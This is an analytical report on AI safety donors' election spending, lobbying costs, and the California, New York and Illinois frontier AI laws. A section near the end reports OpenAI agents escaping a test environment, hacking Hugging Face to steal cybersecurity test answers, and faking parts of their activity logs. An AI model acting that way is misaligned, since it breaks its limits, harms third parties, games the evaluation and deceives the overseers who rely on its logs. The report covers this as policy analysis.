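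The money may have backfired, but the election result doesn't prove it. Graham ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor, according to Gioino (2026), in *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*, so a bad year for Republicans can't be the whole explanation for her loss. But Trump had picked her to take over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and had held three rallies for her, which made it easy to portray her as his puppet. Andrews's ads combined that charge with the data center, so the result doesn't show how much each issue hurt her.

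The spending was also small for a Senate race. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated that Senate advertising costs $200 per vote, so $4.8 million would buy 24,000 votes. About 1.7 million people voted in South Carolina's 2022 election for governor, so 24,000 votes would be worth 1.4 points at similar turnout. That could decide a very close race, but it could not make up for a 10-point handicap.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers broader evidence of a backlash. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Judging whether this hurt them requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who held similarly competitive seats and won. If most of those winners were boosters too, the 13 losses are weak evidence of a backlash. In the closest races, most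 Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those whom Public First supported, which suggests that the national swing was the main cause. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, though it was rising faster than any other.

### Contested seats and the majority

The networks put little of their money into the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while the two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. The percentage depends on which races count as contested. The $4.8 million spent on Graham is 6 percent of the cycle's $79 million, so Sledge may have counted South Carolina as safely Republican.

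Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. The persuasion research suggests another reason to avoid spending on the November general elections, where party labels leave advertisers few voters to win over. A group that wants allies in both parties also has little to gain from helping either one win a majority.

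Which party holds the majority may matter more for AI policy than any individual candidate, because the majority chooses the committee chairs. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and almost all the money behind that win came from donors outside AI safety. An AI safety donor who had tried to influence that outcome would have contributed a very small share of the total spending, and would have given up the bipartisan approach that Public First had chosen.

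### Why federal money attracts opposing money

Members of Congress help set rules for the whole country, so both AI networks have reason to care about the same race. Both raise money nationally and can move it to any district within days. Federal filings reveal large expenditures almost immediately, so each side can see how much it has to spend to match the other. In February, Public First was spending $450,000 to counter $1.1 million of attacks. By the primary, the groups supporting Bores had spent $2.42 for every dollar Think Big spent.

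If opposing dollars are equally effective and each dollar spent draws *r* dollars in response, the net effect of spending *D* is

*D* × (1 − *r*).

A donor keeps 90 percent of the benefit at *r* = 0.1, which is close to Neyman's discount, and none of it at *r* = 1. If all the support for Bores was a reaction to the attack on him, Leading the Future faced an *r* of about 2.4 and would have done better not to spend the money. Some of that support would surely have come anyway, since Anthropic employees and other safety donors had their own reasons to want Bores in Congress.

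In California's Assembly District 67, by contrast, interest groups spent $9.2 million and the other side spent only $500,000. State spending can therefore go unopposed for longer, at least while safety donors have no committee there. Federal spending is not always opposed either. Up to late June, Manhattan was the only primary in which AI networks opposed each other directly, and in most House races only one network was active. In either system, a donor who picks an open primary that the other side has overlooked may face no organized AI opposition. Other opponents may still appear, as Bloomberg did, and an estimate based only on the AI industry's plans would not have included him.

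### One member among 435

A new House member has one of 435 votes, chairs no committee and cannot bring a bill to the floor. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that freshmen may have little influence on policy and much depends on which party holds the majority and which committees the new members join.

Neyman was far more generous, guessing that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. If influence were divided equally among the 535 members of both chambers, each would have 0.19 percent, so Bores would have had to matter about ten times as much as the average member. If he had only average influence, the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would rise from Neyman's $4.25 million to about $45 million.

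Ten times the average is conceivable for a specialist. Most members have no settled view on how to test a frontier model or what a developer should report, and a colleague who does can write the text that others later vote on. This happens in committee, where a bill is still in draft and one well-prepared member can change a definition or add a reporting duty without a public fight. Members can also use the annual spending bills, because Congress has to fund the government even when a separate AI bill has no chance of passing. A member can seek money in them for an agency that tests AI models, or instructions on how the agency should use it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, made the related point that election spending shapes "who is at the table" when members write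 new laws.

A member of Congress can also do useful work besides voting. KSL reports that after the White House helped stop a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to disclose risks, Maloy carried messages between state legislators and the administration about Utah's approach. A state legislator has less access to the administration, and an outside group might spend heavily on lobbyists to get it.

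This reply is strongest for a member who joins the right committee, belongs to the majority and stays for years. Party leaders control committee assignments and seldom give newcomers the most powerful ones. Staying is easier in a district like New York's 12th, where the winner of one hard primary may hold the seat for decades. Nadler entered Congress in 1992. But seniority gained in the 2030s will be of little use if Congress writes the main AI laws in 2027.

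## What it costs to lobby state capitols, Congress and federal agencies

A donor who expects Congress to write the main AI laws in 2027 has little time to elect new members and wait for them to gain seniority. Lobbying avoids that wait and can start with a small budget. In early 2026, two AI safety groups spent less on a ten-week campaign for a frontier AI bill in Nebraska than Meta spends on federal lobbying in a day.

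### What the money buys

Most of a lobbying budget pays for people's time. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that companies spend mainly on advising officials and drafting legislative proposals, often through industry groups. An advocacy group that is new to a state usually hires a local firm whose lobbyists know the legislators and can get meetings with them. The group's own staff supply the technical help.

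Drafting is a large part of that help. A legislator who likes the idea of safety plans still needs text that defines a frontier developer, sets a threshold and gives someone the power to enforce it. A group can write the text once and offer it in several states, which keeps the cost per state low. The group's staff then answer the sponsor's questions, suggest amendments and testify at the hearing.

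The rest goes to showing legislators that a bill has support. Groups commission polls, pay for text messages that ask voters to contact their representatives, and look for allies whom legislators already trust, such as churches or parents' organizations. Much of this spending never appears in lobbying reports, which often leave out polling and advertising.

Lobbyists spend a surprising amount of their time on legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbying mostly helps sympathetic legislators pursue goals they already hold, by giving them information and labor. On that view, a lobbying budget is worth little in a legislature where no one will sponsor the bill, and a donor may first have to help elect someone who will.

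### Small staffs and borrowed expertise

Outside help should matter more where legislators have less help of their own. The political scientist Peverill Squire built an index that compares each state legislature with Congress, which scores 1, on members' pay, staff per member and days in session. In Squire's *Measuring State Legislative Professionalism* (2007), using 2003 data, California scored highest among the states at 0.63, New York was second at 0.48, and Utah scored 0.07. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and Nebraska's meets for 60 working days in even-numbered years.

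In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied who uses bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed network that gives conservative state legislators bills to copy. Legislators relied on its text more when they were junior and when their legislature had short sessions and few staff.

AI safety groups can offer the same kind of help, but they lack the council's decades of conferences and personal ties. The states with the least legislative staff are also rarely home to many leading AI companies. California has a full-time legislature with its own policy experts, and every large AI company is ready to advise it. Still, few legislative offices anywhere employ someone who can define a frontier model well, so free expertise probably has some value in Sacramento and in Congress too.

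### The Nebraska campaign

Encode and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes state AI safety bills, hired Nebraska lobbyists from the same firm within days of each other in early January 2026. By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 between them, not counting staff time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

On 15 January, Republican Senator Tanya Storer introduced LB 1083, which resembled the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The bill applied to companies that train models with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations and, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, have at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent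 danger. It also covered chatbots with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States. Frontier developers faced fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The Washington Examiner treats the groups' registration shortly before the bill's introduction as a sign that they were driving the bill. They may well have been, but a group that had already agreed to help a senator would also register just before the bill appeared. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from elected officials themselves.

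For the 9 February hearing, Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists the Secure AI Project, the attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference, the Nebraska Family Alliance and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the supporters. Nobody testified against the bill. Storer then made it her priority bill, which improves a bill's chance of reaching the floor.

On 24 March the committee advanced LB 1083 by 7 votes to 0, but with an amendment that replaced the entire text with another senator's bill on chatbots that have humanlike features. The amendment removed the safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. The full legislature never voted on the new version, and LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on 17 April.

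Legislators did pass a narrower chatbot bill, LB 1185. The same committee heard it on the day of Storer's hearing, and Google supported it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* quotes Tech Nebraska, a business group, calling it "a constructive starting point". The committee advanced it 8–0. Legislators later folded it into a larger package, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor signed three days before Storer's bill died. A legislator who wanted to act on AI therefore had an option that the industry did not oppose.

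The White House also opposed Storer's bill. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported that the White House had discussed the Nebraska and Tennessee bills with state officials. The news site PYMNTS, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* article, said that Storer had abandoned her legislation and attributed this to the administration's leverage. Under a December 2025 executive order, states with AI laws the administration disliked could lose federal broadband money. A White House official called the conversations with state officials routine.

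### One memo in Utah

In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a frontier AI bill, HB 286, days later. The group also commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, and cited the result in mass text messages to voters. On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

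The bill died, and neither a letter of protest nor a billboard campaign revived it. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump to object to the pressure, and that the bill's supporters bought billboards attacking David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI.

In Tennessee, where the two groups had also hired lobbyists and commissioned a poll, the bill's sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, compromised. He told a committee that he had amended the bill at the White House's suggestion. The state technology news site StateScoop found that the amendments had narrowed the bill considerably by the time it reached the Senate floor.

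Three campaigns are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show a weakness of state lobbying. It is cheap partly because few others compete for legislators' attention, and one call from the White House can end that advantage. Republican legislators are more exposed to this pressure than Democrats in Sacramento or Albany, who may gain from defying Trump.

The Nebraska money could still have been a reasonable bet when the groups spent it. If it had raised the bill's chance of becoming law by 5 percentage points, each point would have cost $10,000, compared with Eric Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 for a point on a single House seat. But the 5-point figure is hypothetical, and the real increase was probably close to zero once the White House intervened. The groups can reuse their draft and coalition in 2027, which will have some value if the White House loses interest or influence.

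### Sacramento and Albany

Most of the $39 million that technology companies spent on California politics in 2025 was not lobbying. As CalMatters reported, the total includes campaign contributions and "behested payments", which are donations a company makes to a nonprofit at an official's request. Meta made 34 behested payments, worth $1,245,000 in total. The $39 million is not comparable with federal lobbying totals, which exclude both campaign contributions and behested payments.

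Technology companies spent much less on lobbying than on campaigns. Four of them spent about $8.5 million on lobbying in total. Meta spent at least $4.6 million, Google more than $3.5 million, Anthropic over $200,000 in its first year of reporting such expenses in California, and OpenAI over $155,000. The oil and gas industry spent a similar amount overall, but almost $34 million of it went to lobbying and $5.3 million to campaigns. That may be because oil companies have had decades to build relationships in Sacramento, while technology companies were preparing for an election that might give them friendlier legislators.

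Spending also rises sharply when a serious bill is advancing. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, Google spent $10 million in California to fight AI regulation and a bill that would have made technology companies fund journalism. That is almost three times what it spent there in 2025. Whenever safety groups support a strong bill, they should expect opponents to spend at the higher level.

TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on issue advocacy in California in 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying there and more than OpenAI did. A few hundred thousand dollars a year is therefore enough to match what either lab spends in Sacramento, but it is far less than Meta or Google spends.

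New York has no comparable total. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies had increased their AI lobbying there since 2023. Anthropic registered to lobby there for the first time in July 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision.

### Congress

Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a total of $109 million for the industry. Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024.

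These companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and children's safety, and their filings don't show how much of the money went to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead counted what Washington lobbyists received from all clients for AI-related work, which came to almost $130 million for 2025. That figure probably overstates spending on AI rules, because it includes clients who wanted contracts or help with data centers.

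| Company | Federal, 2025 | California, 2025 | Federal, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | At least $4.6 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | Over $3.5 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | No figure found | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | No figure found | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | Over $155,000 | $1.2 million |
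| Anthropic | Under $3.6 million | Over $200,000 | $1.97 million |

In 2025, Google spent almost four times as much on federal lobbying as on lobbying California's state government. Meta spent almost six times as much, and OpenAI about 19 times. The companies may be relying on their trade associations to lobby in California, or they may care more about Congress and the federal agencies.

Federal lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and trade groups spent $41.8 million in the first half of the year, up 10 percent from the same months of 2025. Its list omits Amazon, which spent $17.9 million in 2025. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. They had 307 in the first quarter, according to Fortune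 (2026).

The AI labs account for some of the fastest growth. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, a record for each. Both spent more in the second. In the third, the two labs and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta's spending, however, has leveled off. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, nearly $6 million in the second and $5.9 million in the third, the last figure from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Its nine-month total of about $19 million is slightly below its 2025 pace.

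The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025. Big Tech spent $105 million, about 340 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance on AI rules, since other safety groups lobby too and the companies also lobby on many other issues. The companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic lobbies on AI safety standards and supports some rules, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic also has commercial interests, so a safety group can't count on it to lobby in the group's place.

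Lobbying spending per legislator roughly indicates how crowded each capitol is. Big Tech spent $196,000 per member of Congress in 2025, while the four companies with known figures spent about $70,000 per California legislator. The Action Fund spent about $580 per member of Congress that year. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project spent about $1,000 per senator in ten weeks. A safety group can thus have a significant presence in a small capitol on a budget that would barely be noticed in Washington.

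Safety groups may nonetheless get more from an additional dollar in Congress because they are outspent there. Another $1 million would add 1 percent to Big Tech's federal lobbying spending but would more than quadruple the Action Fund's. The first lobbyist who can explain a safety bill to a committee's staff probably matters more than a company's hundredth. A safety group can also reach the few dozen members who handle AI bills without paying for access to all 535.

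### Federal agencies

Agencies make many decisions about AI without a new law from Congress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards with officials from the White House and the Commerce Department and with members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Federal disclosures list the agencies a company contacted but don't divide the spending among them, so the cost of a campaign aimed at Commerce alone can't be determined.

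The Commerce Department matters because its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips and can also cover AI models. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and develops guidelines for measuring their risks. CAISI can't compel a company to do anything. It depends on developers for access, and on Congress and the department for its budget.

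To issue an ordinary regulation, an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments from anyone and must respond to the significant ones. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down. Filing a comment is free, but a detailed one may take an expert a few weeks to write. Groups can also ask to meet with the White House office that reviews major rules before agencies issue them.

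CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, regularly ask outsiders for advice on testing. A research group that has built a good test for dangerous capabilities can offer it to CAISI and may influence what the government measures without hiring a lobbyist.

Tax law makes it cheaper for donors to fund work on agency rules than lobbying on legislation. The limits on lobbying by charities cover attempts to influence legislation but not agency rules, so a 501(c)(3) can work on regulations without using up its lobbying allowance, and private foundations can fund that work. A top-bracket donor can also deduct the gift and so, for the same after-tax cost, can give up to about 1.5 times as much to agency work as to a lobbying campaign in Congress.

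These channels are much weaker for the decisions that have mattered most to frontier developers. Congress exempted export controls from the usual notice and comment process, so Commerce can impose them immediately. It did so on 12 June 2026, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

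An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But after OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

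In such a system, a safety group has no proposal to comment on and may not learn which tests the government ran. It can brief CAISI's staff, ask members of Congress to demand answers, or sue for records. Companies have better access because officials have to negotiate with them over each model.

Some of that access comes from outside lobbying budgets. Issue One notes that the White House put Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen on its AI advisory council. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes companies and executives giving millions of dollars to President Trump's 2025 inauguration and argues that they gained policy influence in return. Both organizations campaign against money in politics, and neither can show that a gift caused a particular decision. A president who wanted the United States to lead in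 AI might have appointed the same people without the gifts.

### How fast a president can reverse an agency

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that led the government to require reports from developers of the largest models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies would have had to comply. The Trump administration also reversed its own restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which it imposed in April 2025 and abandoned in July.

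Nvidia lobbied heavily in the year of that reversal, but its chief executive also met Trump in person, and China had leverage in trade talks. The $4.9 million in Nvidia's filings is therefore a poor estimate of what it cost to obtain the decision.

In the formula for value per dollar, agency actions score high on reach but low on survival. If the relevant period is ten years, a rule that lasts 15 months has a survival of about 0.12. If the most dangerous decisions about AI will come soon and the relevant period is only two years, the same rule scores 0.6. A donor who expects those decisions soon should therefore value agency actions more than one who expects AI policy to develop over decades.

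Some agency work can outlast a change of president. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it CAISI and gave it a mission more focused on competitiveness and national security. Experienced model testers and the methods they develop may be harder to discard than an executive order.

### What research finds about lobbying money

The effects of lobbying are hard to measure because organizations choose when to lobby. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014), a review by the economists John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter, identifies this as the central problem. Lobbying looks more effective than it is if a company spends most when it is about to win and wants to secure the details, but it looks useless if the company spends most when it is desperate and about to lose. De Figueiredo and Richter urged researchers to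 study cases where lobbying changed for reasons unrelated to the chance of winning. They also noted that corporations and trade associations account for more than four-fifths of lobbying spending, so the research is less informative about advocacy groups.

The largest study of ordinary policy fights found little connection between money and results. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington about 98 issues and followed each issue for four years. They chose the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so the study wasn't limited to famous fights.

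Policy did not change at all on about six issues in ten, but when it did, the change was usually large. The side with more money won only about half the time, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together, so the two sides were more evenly matched than they would appear from a list of the largest spenders. Another reason was that existing policy already reflected advantages powerful groups had won in the past, so those groups mostly had to prevent change.

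The tendency for nothing to happen, like the Senate's 60-vote threshold, hurts AI safety groups when they ask Congress for a new law and helps them when they defend state laws there. It also hurts them when they propose state bills, as in Nebraska, although the number of AI laws that states have passed suggests it is weaker in the states than in Congress. The finding about money may apply less well here, because technology companies outspend AI safety groups by far more than was typical in the fights Baumgartner and his colleagues studied.

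The returns to lobbying are much clearer when a client wants something narrow. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman examined universities seeking grants that Congress writes into spending bills. Universities whose own senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee gained at least $11 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. They found no detectable gain for other universities. A safety group seeking a few million dollars for CAISI in a spending bill has a similar goal, and the results suggest starting with the appropriators who already have a reason to help.

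Lobbying can be worth the expense even if its effect is very small. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008. The spending changed a policy's chance of passing only slightly, but the stakes were so large that companies earned an average return of more than 130 percent. The same reasoning applies to lobbying for a law that might prevent a catastrophe, but AI safety donors will never see the return, so they can't use it to learn which lobbying worked.

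Experiments in state legislatures give the best evidence for inexpensive tactics. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent district-level results to a random half of the state House. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents call randomly chosen legislators to support an anti-bullying bill. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) estimates that the calls raised the chance of a vote for it by about 12 percentage points.

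Encode's polling and text messages in Utah used both ideas. In neither experiment was the White House threatening to withhold federal money, and legislators may trust polls from university researchers more than polls from a group promoting a bill. The Michigan result is still large for a tactic that takes a few dozen calls per legislator, but the tactic works only if the bill reaches a vote, and Storer's bill never did.

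## What state campaigns have won and how far the laws reach

Encode and the Secure AI Project, whose bill died in Nebraska, had already sponsored California's SB 53. In September 2025 it became the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three laws are weaker than the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

### The veto of SB 1047

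State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused serious harm.

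Opponents weakened the bill before it reached the governor. An early version described by Brookings would have created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Wiener removed the division in August 2024 and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. OpenAI still opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in late September. His reasons were that the bill was too broad and took too little account of actual risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

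Through the letter, federal officeholders helped stop a state bill, so a donor who helps elect a member of Congress may also gain or lose an ally in fights over state bills.

### What opponents removed from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. In a June 2025 report, they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks those disclosures. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July. By September he had made many concessions, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed in its analysis of the bill.

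| Provision | Before the concessions | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Annual, starting in 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
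| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Certain critical incidents | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if harm results |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were still listed as opponents in September despite the concessions.

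The whistleblower section also became narrower and now protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger in other work has to rely on older labor law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' objections to this change.

### The duties in SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it secures its model weights and how it uses outside evaluators,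 but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

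Large developers must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

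California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks these rules or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Even a company at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so the penalty is unlikely to deter a company that would profit from an early release, though bad publicity or an investigation might.

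### New York's late rewrite

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the amended law. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

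The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They removed the ban on risky releases and replaced a threshold based on training costs with one of $500 million in revenue. The new maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

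New York kept or added some terms that are stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, partly funded by developers, will administer the law and can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rulemaking power may prove more valuable than the shorter deadline, because the office can fill in details without another fight in the legislature. California's attorney general lost a similar power in the SB 53 negotiations.

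### Audits return in 2026

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the other two but adds a requirement they lack, annual audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins.

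California took a smaller step that September. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

| Law | Incident reports | Outside audits of developers | Maximum penalty | Takes effect |
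|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Annual, from 2026 | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeats | Never |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None required | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | $1 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | January 2027, in part 2028 |

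A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The vetoed bill would have required audits two years before Illinois will, which fits that estimate.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, describing an investigation by the evaluator METR, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

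*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might meet the first two conditions but doubted that it met the third.

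They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. The state official also spoke before METR's findings appeared. Whether the hack showed a higher catastrophic risk is still debatable.

The 2025 concessions probably mattered here, because before them Senator Scott Wiener's office had described the bill's reporting duty as covering major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, but it set the terms of the outside investigation, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards were adequate. The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report, since SB 53 requires the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

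In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after a hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack did more to change the company's position than the sponsors' lobbying had in 2025. A group with a draft amendment and a willing sponsor ready when the next incident occurs may get more from a small budget than it could in an ordinary year.

### Enforcement so far

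California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53 should not get the credit for this. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company.

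No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), published on the anonymous site Intelligibberish, discusses a February allegation that OpenAI rated a coding model as high-risk and then did not apply the safeguards in its own framework. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The site is a weak source, but the dispute shows how a company can contest a duty when it wrote the terms itself.

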